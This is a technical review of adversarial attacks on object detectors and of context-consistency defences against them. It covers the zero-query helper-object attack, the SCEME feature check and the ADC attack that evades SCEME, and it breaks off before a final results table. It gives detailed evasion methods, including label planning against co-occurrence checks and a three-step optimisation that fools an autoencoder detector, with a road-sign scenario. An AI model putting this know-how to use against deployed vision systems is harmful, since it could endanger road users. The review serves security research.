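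These are the same three labels as in the genuine photo of the harbour car park, so no check that uses only the labels can tell the two lists apart. The boxes would still look odd, because the "car" is now the size of a road sign and hangs above the street, but the pair rule doesn't use size or position.

The algorithm as printed compares each helper's label with the target label but never compares the helpers' labels with each other. At $\eta = 0$, the labels that go with "boat" include both "stop sign" and "cow", which never appear together in the invented table. A plan containing all three would therefore fail the check it was meant to pass. Attackers could fix this by comparing each new label with all those already chosen, which adds almost no computation.

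An even cruder way to satisfy the pair rule is to give every object the target label. There are then no pairs of different labels to look up, so the attacker doesn't need a co-occurrence table. One of the paper's examples is close to this, with an attack that tries to turn a dog, a sofa, a cat and a person into four boats.

### Results against the known detector

In the main tests, on VOC images, Cai and colleagues allowed up to 50 optimisation steps for each altered image. Faster R-CNN served as the known detector, on which the attacker can calculate gradients directly. The joint success rates were:

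| Attack | Budget 50 | Budget 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels for all objects | 34.0% | 30.4% |
| Victim object only ("Few-Query 0") | 60.0% | 48.2% |
| Consistent labels, chosen at random | 90.0% | 65.2% |
| Consistent labels, chosen with the success matrix | 92.6% | 70.6% |

The paper emphasises the comparison with random labels, where the guided attack gains 58.6 points at a budget of 50. But that baseline is an unusually poor attack because it also gives random labels to the other objects, which creates new clashes that a simpler attack would avoid. In one example, it changes the labels of three chairs to dog, bus and bird. The detector reports all three labels as intended, but the context check flags the combination.

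An attacker who knew nothing about context would more naturally change only the victim object. The entry called "Few-Query 0" appears to be this kind of attack. It is the starting point of a scheme modelled on the helper-object attack. The first plan contains only the target label, and one object is added after each failed attempt. The examples in the supplement fit this reading, since the attack on the dog, sofa, cat and person changed four objects after three failed attempts. The one exception is that objects that substantially overlap the victim also receive the target label, because Cai and colleagues found that giving them a different label made success less likely.

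Against this baseline, the guided plan gains 32.6 points at a budget of 50 and 22.4 at a budget of 10. These gains are still large, but little more than half of those over random labels. The pair rule already failed to stop most victim-only attacks at a budget of 50.

The gain is smaller again on COCO. At a budget of 50, the victim-only attack has a joint success rate of 71.4%, and the guided plan raises it to 85.0%. At a budget of 10, the guided plan raises the rate from 47.2% to 58.2%. COCO has fewer unfamiliar pairs, so a random target label is more likely to fit without planning.

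Most of the benefit comes from making the labels consistent. On VOC, the success matrix adds 5.4 points at a budget of 10, nothing at 40 and 2.6 points at 50. An attacker could leave out the matrix, the part of the method that takes the most work, and lose very little.

The check in these experiments seems to have been the most permissive version of the pair rule, which rejects only pairs of labels that never appear together in the training photos. Requiring pairs to appear together more often would catch more victim-only attacks. It would help less against an attacker who plans several label changes, because labels such as "person" would still be available as long as the target label is fairly common.

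### Results against unseen detectors

The attack is much weaker when the defender uses a detector that the attacker doesn't know. At a budget of 10 on VOC, images built against Faster R-CNN had these joint success rates on three others:

| Attack | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels for all objects | 13.8% | 15.6% | 17.8% |
| Victim object only | 14.8% | 14.0% | 20.2% |
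| Consistent labels, chosen with the success matrix | 23.2% | 27.4% | 28.2% |
| Up to six attempts with feedback | 35.8% | 40.2% | 46.2% |

Even the guided attack fails about three times out of four. Success rates are lower still, at 15% to 25%, when Libra R-CNN is the known detector and the other three are unseen. With Faster R-CNN as the known detector and a budget of 50, the guided attack succeeds 51% to 62% of the time, but changes of that size are easier to notice.

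Here too, planning adds 8 to 13 points to the victim-only attack at a budget of 10, and more than 20 points at a budget of 50. The matrix is only approximate because it was measured on a different detector from the one under attack, but choosing labels with it still improved on a random choice of consistent labels by 2 to 4 points at a budget of 10.

The last row of the table shows how much feedback helps. The attacker there has no success matrix and picks consistent labels at random, but can look at the detector's output and try again. According to the abstract, the single guided attempt does better than up to three rounds of this random attack. That is generally true for budgets of 20 and above, but at a budget of 10 the guided attempt beats only the first two rounds. UC Riverside calls the zero-query attack more effective, which is fair if the attacker has only one chance, but an attacker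 who can safely make six attempts does better with feedback.

This gives the defender a reason to limit or monitor repeated submissions. A context check can help by flagging a failed attempt, but only if the attempt produces an odd combination of labels. If the detector still reports the correct labels, its output shows no sign of the attempt.

### How much of this is due to the check

Joint success rates don't show why an attempt failed. The detector may still have output the victim's true label, or it may have output the target label and the check caught the change. Cai and colleagues report no run without the check, so readers can't tell from their tables how many failures came from each cause.

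The nearest substitute comes from a later attack paper by the same group, *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023). They changed one object per image, with no context check in place, and again used 500 VOC images with two to six objects and a budget of 10. When they built the images against Faster R-CNN alone, the fooling rate on that detector was 74.7%.

If the two set-ups were equivalent, the pair rule would reduce the success rate of changing one object from 74.7% without a check to 48.2%, stopping about a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Planning a consistent list would bring the rate back up to 70.6%, only about four points below the rate with no check.

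The same calculation gives less consistent results for the unseen detectors. Without a check, the fooling rates were 31.3% for RetinaNet, 31.2% for Libra R-CNN and 29.8% for FoveaBox. The guided attack's rate is within two points of this on FoveaBox but eight points lower on RetinaNet. The papers drew their test images separately and may have used different optimisation settings, but the comparison still suggests that the pair rule has a small effect against an attacker who knows the detector and plans for the check. On unseen detectors, most failures probably come from poor transfer rather than from the check.

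In their supplement, Cai, Tan and Asif compare their method's rates with those of the zero-query attack and conclude that their method is clearly better. This comparison needs more caution because the zero-query rates count only images that passed the check, whereas the rates for their own method count every image in which the victim received the target label.

### When the plan fails

Because all the changes in a plan share one perturbation budget, they can interfere with one another. Cai and colleagues describe a "vanishing effect", in which an altered object disappears from the detector's output instead of receiving its new label. They see this more often at low budgets. In one photo, the zero-query attack tried to turn a dog, a sofa and a cat into boats and leave a person unchanged. The sofa became a boat, but the dog and the cat vanished. Since the dog was the victim object, the attack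 failed, even though "person, boat" is a consistent list. In another photo, the attack tried to turn a horse into a cat, but the unseen detector detected a sheep.

Helper objects don't need the same precision. A helper can vanish, because the pair rule can't detect a removal. In the attempt to produce four boats, the person and the cat disappeared, and the attack still counted as a success because the dog had become a boat. At the junction, the detector can stop reporting the stop sign or give it any label, not just "car", that goes with a boat and the rest of the scene. The extra condition is therefore easier to meet than you might expect from the number of changed objects.

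Cai and colleagues also tried JPEG compression as a defence, since it discards fine detail and may damage a delicate perturbation. They used light compression, with a quality setting of 95, and concluded that the defence fails. At a budget of 50, it lowered the guided attack's success rate on Faster R-CNN only from 92.6% to 89.2%. At a budget of 10, where the changes are hardest to see, compression had a larger effect, lowering the rate from 70.6% to 55.8% on Faster R-CNN and to between 15% and 21% on the unseen detectors.

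### The assumptions behind the attack

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker and defender share the same context model, a co-occurrence table built from the same kind of photos and the same set of labels. In practice, the defender might use labels the attacker doesn't know about or photos collected in different places. They suggest adding controlled differences between the two models to see how quickly the attack loses its advantage. The high correlation between VOC and COCO makes a sudden loss unlikely, but it isn't a substitute for that experiment.

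They also tested only the pair rule. A defender could check size and position too, or give the list of labels to a language model such as SCENE-BERT, which scores each label by how predictable it is from the rest. Some consistent plans would probably fail one of these checks, such as the one with a "car" the size of a road sign.

However, planning against a stricter label check needn't be difficult. The check uses only labels and boxes, so an attacker with a similar model can score candidate lists before changing any pixels. At the junction, once the car's new label is fixed, the two remaining objects can each take any of 20 VOC labels, which gives 400 lists to try. Making the detector output the chosen list is harder, and a stricter check would leave fewer achievable lists. These experiments don't show how much that would lower the success rate.

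The success matrix takes a lot of work to prepare. It covers 380 possible changes from one label to another for VOC and 6,320 for COCO. The attacker has to measure each change on many images, and repeat the measurements for every detector, budget and attack method. The attacker can then reuse the matrix for any number of images. In the experiments, the attack works almost as well without it.

Cai and colleagues recommend that defenders keep updating their training data and label sets and develop more sophisticated context models. New labels could help by giving the attacker more objects to account for, but new photos alone would only add to the permitted pairs.

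### Training a generator for whole scenes

The attacks so far optimise a perturbation for each image separately. *GAMA* (Aich, Ta and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a neural network, called a generator, to perturb any image in a single pass. Training uses CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text. For each training photo, CLIP finds the worst match among a random selection of phrases such as "car and bicycle", and the generator learns to push the photo's internal features towards that phrase. A co-occurrence table removes phrases whose two objects never appear together. The attack aims for any wrong answer, so it has no victim object or target label. It still transfers well to detectors. At a budget of 10, a generator trained on VOC reduced average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, on COCO from 0.582 to 0.172 for Faster R-CNN and from 0.607 to 0.080 for DETR.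 GAMA also did better than earlier generators against a co-occurrence check on multi-label classifiers, which list the objects in a picture without locating them. But the test pools the label pairs from all images, so it doesn't show how many individual images would pass. Training took about an hour on one graphics card for VOC and ten hours for COCO.

### Later attacks without context planning

The helper-object attack was meant to improve transfer to unknown detectors, and later work found a more effective way to do that. When an attacker optimises an image against two detectors at once, the one with the larger loss dominates. Cai, Tan and Asif found that YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times that of Faster R-CNN, so an unweighted combination mostly fooled YOLOv3. They rescaled the losses to give each detector a similar influence, then adjusted the weights after each query based on how the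 detector under attack responded.

With the same two known detectors, a budget of 10 and five queries, this raised the fooling rate on VOC from 22.6% to 53.2% for RetinaNet and from 20.2% to 29.0% for DETR. The attack used no helper labels. On RetinaNet, rescaling alone reached 30.9% in a single attempt, higher than the helper-object attack with all its retries. On DETR it reached only 12.2%, and the remaining improvement came from the feedback. With five known detectors instead of two, the rates after five queries were 68.9% for RetinaNet and 53.2% for DETR.

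This makes context look less important for fooling an unprotected detector. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, a 2024 study of five detectors in which the attacker alters one object to disrupt another, does cite earlier evidence that contextual attacks work best when they change the target together with its surroundings. But altering the surrounding pixels is different from giving the surrounding objects plausible labels, and the comparison between random and context-chosen helpers gives only weak evidence that plausible labels help.

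Against a defender who checks the labels, a consistent plan and better-balanced losses would complement each other. The plan determines which labels the attacker targets, and the balancing makes an unknown detector more likely to produce them. Transfer was the main weakness of the zero-query attack, so its rates of 23% to 28% on unseen detectors may not be a lasting limit.

Changing a label without knowledge of the detector can still be difficult. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) compares five query-based attacks. Under one tight limit on the total size of the perturbation, the best method removed an object in 4.4% of attempts, but none changed a label in more than 0.6%. This limit differs from a per-pixel budget of 10 levels, so these rates can't be compared with the earlier ones. They do suggest that removing an object is easier than changing its label, and a label check is also worst at detecting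 removals.

In their 2023 work, Cai, Tan and Asif also found that an image built to fool object detectors rarely fooled a segmentation model, which is what a check comparing the two relies on. But when they included both kinds of model in the optimisation, a single altered image could fool both. In tests on 500 street scenes, success rates against an unseen detector and an unseen segmentation model were between 60% and 70% at a budget of 10, and above 80% at 20. They measured the two rates separately and ran no consistency check, so the share of images on which both models gave matching false answers could be lower.

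## Checking the detector's internal features for context

Li and colleagues built SCEME for the Faster R-CNN detector. It is harder to evade than a check on labels alone because it also uses the numerical features from which the detector computes its labels. These features cover regions missing from the detector's final list of objects, such as a zebra crossing for which it has no category, or a pedestrian whom an attack has turned into "background". To go unnoticed, a false label must therefore fit the other labels, and the region's features and its links to the rest of the image must resemble those of a real object with that label.

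SCEME (short for "structure context model") has two parts. The first describes how each region relates to its surroundings, and the second tests whether that description is normal for the label the detector reported.

### A graph of regions

The first part builds on *Structure Inference Net* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a context-aware detector designed to improve accuracy rather than security. Ordinary Faster R-CNN sometimes labelled boats on a river as cars, and adding information about the whole scene raised the average precision for boats on VOC from 54.0% to 60.9%.

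SCEME represents each region proposal from the first stage of Faster R-CNN as a node in a graph. Another node represents the whole image, and every pair of nodes is connected. Each region $i$ starts with a vector $r_i$ of 4,096 features, then receives one message from the other regions and one from the whole image.

For the message from the other regions, an attention score determines how much region $j$ matters to region $i$. Liu and colleagues compute it as

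$$e_{j \to i} = \mathrm{relu}\left(W_p R_{j \to i}\right) \cdot \tanh\left(W_v [r_i, r_j]\right)$$

Here $R_{j \to i}$ contains the sizes of the two boxes and their relative position, and $W_p$ and $W_v$ are learned weights. The first factor depends on geometry and can't be negative, while the second depends on the features of both regions. If region $i$ is a keyboard, for example, a computer mouse should count for more than a cup, and a nearby mouse for more than a distant one. Li and colleagues add up the features of all the other regions, weighted by similar scores, to get the message $v_i = \sum_{j \neq i} e_{j \to i}\, r_j$. The message from the whole image is the image's feature vector.

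A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network with a memory, then combines a message $v$ with the region's features $r$:

$$\gamma_r = \sigma(W_r[v, r]), \qquad \gamma_u = \sigma(W_u[v, r])$$

$$\tilde{r} = \tanh\left(Wv + U(\gamma_r \odot r)\right), \qquad r' = \gamma_u \odot r + (1 - \gamma_u) \odot \tilde{r}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The reset gate $\gamma_r$ controls how much of the old features goes into the proposed new ones, $\tilde{r}$. The update gate $\gamma_u$ controls how much of the old features remains in the result. If a feature is 0.8 and its proposed new value is 0.2, an update gate of 0.9 gives 0.74, while a gate of 0.3 gives 0.38. SCEME has one GRU for each of the two messages and averages their outputs.

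Li and colleagues left Faster R-CNN unchanged and trained the added layers to detect objects in ordinary images. During training they randomly removed some of each region's own features, which made the network rely more on context. They report that the resulting detector was more accurate than the original.

The check itself still takes its labels from the original Faster R-CNN. What it takes from the added layers is the four gate vectors, which show how the surroundings changed a region's features. Together with the region's original features, they form its context profile:

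$$x = [\,r, \gamma_{u1}, \gamma_{u2}, \gamma_{r1}, \gamma_{r2}\,]$$

The subscripts 1 and 2 distinguish the two GRUs. Each of the five vectors has 4,096 entries, so a profile contains 20,480 numbers.

The profile can reflect all four kinds of context. The message from the whole image covers the relation between an object and its scene. The message from the other regions covers the remaining three, because those regions may lie on the same object, on another object or on the background. The regions aren't labelled with these categories, so the network has to learn how much weight to give each one from sizes, positions and features.

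### One autoencoder for each label

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. The rebuilding works well only for inputs that resemble its training data. Li and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each category, plus one for "background", using context profiles from clean images. Each autoencoder compresses a profile's 20,480 numbers to seven.

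The suspicion score is the reconstruction error under the label $c$ that the detector has reported:

$$S(c, x) = \mathrm{SmoothL1}\left(x, A_c(x)\right)$$

where $A_c$ is the autoencoder for that label. SmoothL1 is a measure of difference that grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones. A high error can have three causes. The region's own features may be unusual for the label, the gates may be unusual, or both may be normal individually but not in combination.

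Training requires no attacked images, but the detector's mistakes can affect it. The algorithm sorts the clean profiles by the label Faster R-CNN gave them rather than the correct label. If the detector regularly mislabels one kind of object on clean images, the autoencoder for the wrong label learns to treat those profiles as normal.

### A misread stop sign, step by step

Suppose the detector at the junction has a "speed-limit sign" category, and six overlapping proposals cover the stop sign. An attacker alters the stop sign's pixels until the second stage labels all six proposals "speed-limit sign".

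The car, the street nameplate and the zebra crossing also have regions, whose features change little because the altered pixels all lie on the sign. For each of the six regions, SCEME computes the message from the other regions and the message from the whole image, and stores the gates. It then passes the profile to the autoencoder for the reported label. The autoencoder for speed-limit signs was trained on real signs, many of them on open stretches of road, and reproduces this profile badly. If the error for any of the six regions exceeds the threshold, SCEME raises an alarm.

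If the attacker hides the sign instead, the six regions go to the autoencoder for "background", and their features are unusual for background. This is a major advantage over label checks, which have no label to check when an object is hidden. The method still needs the first stage to propose a region where the sign is. In the experiments, fewer than 1% of hiding attacks left no region to check, but Li and colleagues excluded attacks on the first stage because, they said, none existed. An attack that suppressed the proposals would remove the sign from the graph, so SCEME would have no profile to score.

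### Results of the six tests

Li and colleagues tested all three attack goals with two kinds of change. The digital attacks used the iterative gradient method and altered pixels only inside the box of one object or one background region. The sticker attacks used smooth patterns in printable colours, added digitally rather than printed. These are the ROC-AUC values for regions:

| Attack | Dataset | Feature squeezing | SCEME, region features only | SCEME |
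|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital mis-categorisation | VOC | 0.724 | 0.866 | 0.938 |
| | COCO | 0.681 | 0.901 | 0.959 |
| Digital hiding | VOC | 0.620 | 0.976 | 0.981 |
| | COCO | 0.682 | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| Digital appearing | VOC | 0.597 | 0.828 | 0.869 |
| | COCO | 0.578 | 0.810 | 0.886 |
| Sticker mis-categorisation | VOC | 0.779 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| | COCO | 0.699 | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| Sticker hiding | VOC | 0.661 | 0.964 | 0.976 |
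| | COCO | 0.687 | 0.954 | 0.968 |
| Sticker appearing | VOC | 0.653 | 0.927 | 0.970 |
| | COCO | 0.540 | 0.971 | 0.989 |

SCEME separates attacked from clean regions well in every test, though it does worst on digital appearing attacks. Results for digital mis-categorisation were similar when a single gradient step replaced the iterative method, at 0.947 on VOC and 0.915 on COCO.

The attacker in all these tests knew the parameters and training data of Faster R-CNN but tried only to make it output the wrong label. The high values therefore show that ordinary attacks produce unusual features, but not how hard it is to avoid producing them. Yin and colleagues later built an adaptive attack that avoided this in most cases.

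On COCO, objects were mislabelled only as one of the 11 categories that had autoencoders. Li, Zhu and colleagues list these in *Supplementary Material for “Connecting the Dots”*: car, dining table, chair, bowl, giraffe, person, zebra, elephant, cow, cat and stop sign. In practice, the attacker chooses the target label and could pick a category with too few examples to train a reliable autoencoder.

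Rates for whole images are less impressive. At the threshold that Yin and colleagues used, with a false positive rate of 10% per image, SCEME caught these shares of the successful attacks that ignored the check:

| | Mis-categorisation | Hiding | Appearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| COCO | 88% | 89% | 81% |

On VOC, more than 40% of invented objects passed the check, even though the attacker made no effort to satisfy it and the threshold caused frequent false alarms.

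### A weak comparison

Li and colleagues emphasise that SCEME beats feature squeezing. Xu, Evans and Qi designed that method for classifiers that give one label per image (*Feature Squeezing*, 2017). It detected 98% of attacks on small images of handwritten digits and 85% on two collections of colour photos, with a false positive rate of about 5% per image. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) then showed that stronger versions of existing attacks could evade it with little visible distortion.

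That weakness doesn't explain the low scores here, since the attackers in Li and colleagues' tests weren't trying to evade feature squeezing either. A more likely cause is how Li and colleagues adapted the method. They trained a new classifier on cropped objects and kept the original squeezing settings. The attacks targeted Faster R-CNN, so many of them may not have fooled the new classifier, and squeezing would then have had no wrong output to change.

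The stop-sign study supports this suspicion. At a false positive rate of 5%, feature squeezing caught 3% of the altered signs, so flagging regions at random would have caught more. The gap between 0.724 and 0.938 is therefore weak evidence that context helps. Comparing SCEME with and without its gates is more informative.

### How much the explicit context adds

In that version, the autoencoders received only the region features $r$, without the four gate vectors. The detector still reached 0.866 on VOC and 0.901 on COCO for digital mis-categorisation, so it doesn't need the explicit context features for much of the detection. For digital hiding attacks, the gate vectors add less than one point.

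For mis-categorisation, the gates still cut ranking errors by more than half. With them, the check ranks a clean region as more suspicious than an attacked one in 6.2% of comparisons on VOC and 4.1% on COCO, compared with 13.4% and 9.9% without them.

Their contribution is clearest when false alarms have to be rare. For the 1,000 altered stop signs in Li and colleagues' case study, the table gives the recall, which is the share that each method caught, at several false positive rates per region:

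| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 8% |
| SCEME, region features only | 33% | 52% | 64% | 83% | 91% |
| SCEME | 54% | 67% | 74% | 89% | 93% |

The gates raise recall by 21 points at the strictest setting and by two at the loosest. A vehicle that checks many regions in every frame would need a strict setting, so the left side of the table matters most. SCEME still misses 46% of the signs there.

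Detecting attacks could be harder on a real street than in this study. The wrong labels presumably came from the ten other categories with autoencoders, such as "giraffe", "bowl" and "car". A speed-limit sign looks much more like a stop sign than any of these does, and it stands beside the same roads, so an autoencoder for speed-limit signs might reproduce the profile of an altered stop sign fairly well.

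The version without gates still has some context, because features in Faster R-CNN also depend on pixels outside the box, so $r$ already contains some information about the surroundings. Li and colleagues did not test appearance without context, which would require computing features from the cropped object alone, or the relations without appearance, which would require using only the gates.

Yin and colleagues found attacks that SCENE-BERT caught but SCEME missed. In one, a peacock was labelled a "boat", and in another, a horse was labelled a "dining table". Both labels clash with the rest of the scene. Yin and colleagues suspect that SCEME's autoencoders may concentrate on the object's visual features rather than on its context.

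### The effect of more regions and more objects

Detection improves as the number of region proposals on the attacked object increases. For digital mis-categorisation attacks, the ROC-AUC rises from 0.830 with one to three regions to 0.950 with nine to twelve on VOC, and from 0.896 to 0.988 on COCO. Li and colleagues attribute this to context between overlapping regions and note that feature squeezing shows no such trend.

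The counting rule may produce part of the increase. An attack counts as detected if any region on the altered object crosses the threshold, so more regions mean more chances of detection. If each region independently had a 50% chance of crossing it, half of the attacks would be detected with one region and 94% with four. Overlapping regions aren't independent, so the real effect would be smaller. The comparison with feature squeezing doesn't rule out this explanation, because that method examined only one crop per object.

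The number of objects in the image has a less regular effect. These are the ROC-AUC values for digital attacks:

| Objects in image | Mis-categorisation, VOC | Mis-categorisation, COCO | Appearing, VOC | Appearing, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.927 | 0.976 | 0.829 | 0.853 |
| 2 | 0.901 | 0.964 | 0.838 | 0.824 |
| 3 | 0.888 | 0.922 | 0.810 | 0.884 |
| 4 | 0.889 | 0.891 | 0.813 | 0.882 |
| 5 | 0.890 | 0.952 | 0.902 | 0.903 |
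| 6 | 0.912 | 0.965 | 0.968 | 0.909 |

Mis-categorisation attacks are easiest to detect in images with one object, although these should be the hardest if detection relied mainly on relations between objects. Li and colleagues suggest that detection falls at first as the number of objects rises, because the objects get smaller and each has fewer regions, until the relations between objects become informative enough to compensate. The pattern fits this explanation, but it also fits a check that relies mostly on appearance. Detection of appearing attacks is clearly higher with five or six objects than with one or two, which is better evidence that context helps. Some of these groups may be small, as Li and colleagues required only 50 attacked examples for each number of objects.

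Position also affects how well appearing attacks are detected. When the invented object doesn't overlap any real object, the ROC-AUC for digital attacks is only 0.748 on VOC and 0.769 on COCO. It rises above 0.9 on both datasets when the invented object's box and a real object's box have an intersection over union of 40% to 50%. An invented pedestrian on an empty stretch of road would therefore be among the hardest attacks to detect, and it could make a vehicle brake suddenly.

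### Alarms on an unaltered neighbour

Messages between regions can also spread the effects of an attack. In one example, an attacker made the detector mislabel a horse, and SCEME flagged the person beside it. The horse's altered features had entered the message to the person's region and changed that region's gates, so the person's profile no longer looked normal. Li and colleagues say this rarely happens, because the person's appearance and the remaining context usually keep the error low, but they give no rate.

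This matters little if the system rejects the whole image after an alarm, but a system that discards only the flagged object would in this case ignore a real person and keep the false label on the horse.

### Related checks on internal features

Like SCEME, feature-based attack detectors for image classifiers are tied to one network. *GraphRectify* (2026) tries to transfer such a detector from one network to another. It models internal features as a graph, and its final tests include attacks that target the classifier and the attack detector together. Since it concerns classifiers, it doesn't show whether a scene-context check would transfer between object detectors.

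Members of the Riverside group also applied the idea to person re-identification, in which a system searches images from other cameras for the person in a given photo. *Multi-Expert Adversarial Attack Detection in Person Re-identification Using Context Inconsistency* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines context as the relations among the search results. For a clean photo, the top 15 results usually resemble the photo and one another, and different re-identification models return many of the same images. An attack tends to disrupt all three patterns. The check measures these similarities and passes them to a small classifier, which, unlike SCEME, needs attacked examples for training. Against an attack designed for re-identification, the check reached a ROC-AUC of 0.998 on one dataset and 0.992 on another.

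Wang and colleagues also tried to evade their own check. When they added a term to the attack that rewards consistent results, detection accuracy fell by 3.5%, even though the attacker had full knowledge of all the re-identification models. They then tried to make every model return the same wrong person. This worked for only 211 of 3,368 photos, and the check flagged 88.6% of those, so about 24 photos, or 0.7% of all attempts, evaded it.

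These results suggest that it is hard to fool several different models in the same way. They are weaker evidence of how well the check resists a determined attacker, because one of the three patterns is a count of shared results. The count changes in jumps, so it gives a gradient-based attack little guidance. Replacing it with a smooth approximation might make the attack stronger.

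## Optimising one image against the detector and the feature check

SCEME achieved its high detection scores on attacks designed only to make the object detector give a wrong output. Yin and colleagues designed ADC ("adversarial attacks against object detection that evade context consistency checks") to alter one image so that Faster R-CNN gives a wrong output and SCEME raises no alarm. Four of the six people who developed ADC had also worked on SCEME.

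### One loss for two goals

The attacker starts by choosing a label for every region the detector proposes. Regions on the victim object get the target label, and all the others keep their true labels. At the junction, the regions on the stop sign should become "speed-limit sign" and those on the car should stay "car". Unlike the zero-query attack, ADC doesn't use helper objects. It also doesn't change the boxes.

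Ideally, the attacker would solve

$$\min_{\delta}\; L_{\mathrm{cls}}\left(P(I+\delta),\, C^{*}\right) + \alpha \sum_i L_{\mathrm{recon}}\left(f_i,\, A_{c_i}(f_i)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $I$ is the clean image, $\delta$ the perturbation, $P(I+\delta)$ the detector's category probabilities for the altered image and $C^{*}$ the list of chosen labels. The context profile of region $i$ in the altered image is $f_i$, and $A_{c_i}$ is the autoencoder for the label the detector now gives that region. The first term is the loss of an ordinary attack. The second adds up the reconstruction errors that SCEME uses as suspicion scores, and $\alpha$ sets their weight. Both terms share the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, so a pixel value that has already moved 10 levels to change a label can't move any further in that direction to make a profile look normal.

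Yin and colleagues expected such an attack to be possible because SCEME uses neural networks to extract and check the context, and an attacker who knows a network's parameters can compute its gradients. But they give two reasons why the attacker can't solve the joint problem directly.

Optimising both terms together is difficult because the autoencoder changes with the predicted label. While the detector still labels the sign "stop sign", the second term rewards a profile that suits a stop sign. Once the label flips to "speed-limit sign", SCEME switches to a different autoencoder, and the earlier progress may be useless or even harmful. The autoencoders are also separate from the detector, so gradients don't flow from the reconstruction error back to the pixels.

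Neither obstacle looks fundamental. The attacker knows the target label in advance and could use that label's autoencoder from the start. ADC also already computes gradients through each network separately, so connecting the two should mostly take programming. Yin and colleagues instead split the problem into three smaller ones and combine their solutions into an approximate answer.

### The three steps

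The first step is an ordinary attack on the detector that does not account for the feature check. Ten iterations of the gradient method, each changing the pixel values by one level, push the detector's output towards the labels in $C^{*}$.

**Find better profiles.** The second step leaves the image alone. The attacker takes the context profiles of the altered image and shifts their numbers to lower the reconstruction error:

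$$\min_{\Delta f}\; \sum_i L_{\mathrm{recon}}\left(f_i + \Delta f_i,\, A_{c_i}(f_i + \Delta f_i)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\Delta f_i\|_\infty \le 0.1$$

There is only one iteration, which moves each of the 20,480 numbers in a profile by at most 0.1. The result, $f_i^{*} = f_i + \Delta f_i$, is close to the current profile but more normal for the false label.

**Adjust the image.** The third step returns to the pixels and looks for a further change that produces these profiles without losing the false label:

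$$\min_{\delta'}\; \sum_i L_{\mathrm{reg}}\left(f_i, f_i^{*}\right) + \beta\, L_{\mathrm{cls}}\left(P, C^{*}\right)$$

where $L_{\mathrm{reg}}$ measures how far the image's actual profiles are from the desired ones, and $\beta$ is 1. This step also has a single iteration of one level, and the total change must stay within the budget of 10.

Suppose a pixel value starts at 120 and the first step moves it to 126. The third step can then leave it anywhere between 125 and 127. With these settings, an attack that evades SCEME differs from an ordinary attack by at most one level per pixel value. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million such values, so these small changes can still add up to a large effect on the internal features.

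Yin and colleagues chose the numbers of iterations by trial and don't report results for other settings. A white-box attacker has a copy of the whole system, so they could repeat the second and third steps, or inspect the result and start again with a different target label. Such an attacker could therefore probably achieve higher success rates than those below.

### Results with full knowledge

Yin and colleagues compared ADC with an attack that uses only the first of the three steps, with the alarm threshold set to flag one clean image in ten. Both attacks could change the whole image.

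| Attack goal | Dataset | Attack | Fooling rate | Bypass rate | Joint success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mis-categorisation | VOC | Ordinary | 97.02% | 19.92% | 19.3% |
| | | ADC | 88.63% | 90.51% | 80.2% |
| | COCO | Ordinary | 93.07% | 11.89% | 11.1% |
| | | ADC | 86.90% | 83.67% | 72.7% |
| Hiding | VOC | Ordinary | 98.57% | 30.14% | 29.7% |
| | | ADC | 98.57% | 87.20% | 86.0% |
| | COCO | Ordinary | 97.27% | 11.19% | 10.9% |
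| | | ADC | 90.82% | 75.52% | 68.6% |
| Appearing | VOC | Ordinary | 90.51% | 43.62% | 39.5% |
| | | ADC | 68.20% | 96.39% | 65.7% |
| | COCO | Ordinary | 78.13% | 19.35% | 15.1% |
| | | ADC | 66.36% | 86.08% | 57.1% |

For mis-categorisation, ADC raises the joint success rate from about 19% to 80% on VOC and from 11% to 73% on COCO. According to the abstract, in most cases ADC fools the detector more than 85% of the time and in most cases it passes the check more than 80% of the time. Both statements are accurate, but an attacker needs both results on the same image, and the joint success rate exceeds 80% in only two of the six tests, both on VOC.

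Having to pass the feature check still lowers the fooling rate for mis-categorisation, by 8 points on VOC and 6 on COCO, because the adjustment that makes the profiles look normal sometimes undoes the false label. The drop is much larger for appearing attacks, at 22 points on VOC and 12 on COCO. To invent an object, the attacker has to make a patch of road or sky produce the features of something that isn't there, which may make it harder to meet a second goal at the same time.

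Alarms reduce the attack's success further. On VOC, the ordinary mis-categorisation attack would succeed 97% of the time without the check, while ADC succeeds 80% of the time with it. About half of the 17-point difference comes from ADC's lower fooling rate and half from alarms.

SCEME's check also flags 10% of clean images, which makes its alarms on attacked images less impressive. On VOC, it flagged 9.5% of the images on which ADC succeeded in changing a label, about as many as random flagging at a 10% rate would have caught. It flagged only 3.6% of the appearing attacks on VOC, a lower rate than for clean images. The check retained some value on COCO, where it flagged 16% of the successful mis-categorisation attacks, 24% of the hiding attacks and 14% of the appearing attacks.

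A defender would probably want false alarms on fewer than one image in ten. Raising the threshold to achieve this could only let more attacks through.

Yin and colleagues also plotted the reconstruction errors. Ordinary attacks generally produced higher errors than clean images, while the errors for ADC had nearly the same distribution as those for clean images. The same pattern appeared in separate plots for each VOC category, so the result doesn't depend on a few weak autoencoders.

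SCEME caught most ordinary hiding attacks, so Yin and colleagues' argument that hiding an object generally breaks no contextual rule doesn't explain why ADC's hiding attacks succeed. ADC presumably removes the unusual features that reveal a hidden object, and on VOC it does so without lowering the fooling rate.

### Attacking with a substitute system

In the gray-box test, the attacker trains a substitute detector and a substitute set of autoencoders, runs the three steps against them and then tries the finished images on the real system. A further test keeps full knowledge but allows changes only inside the region under attack. The joint success rates were:

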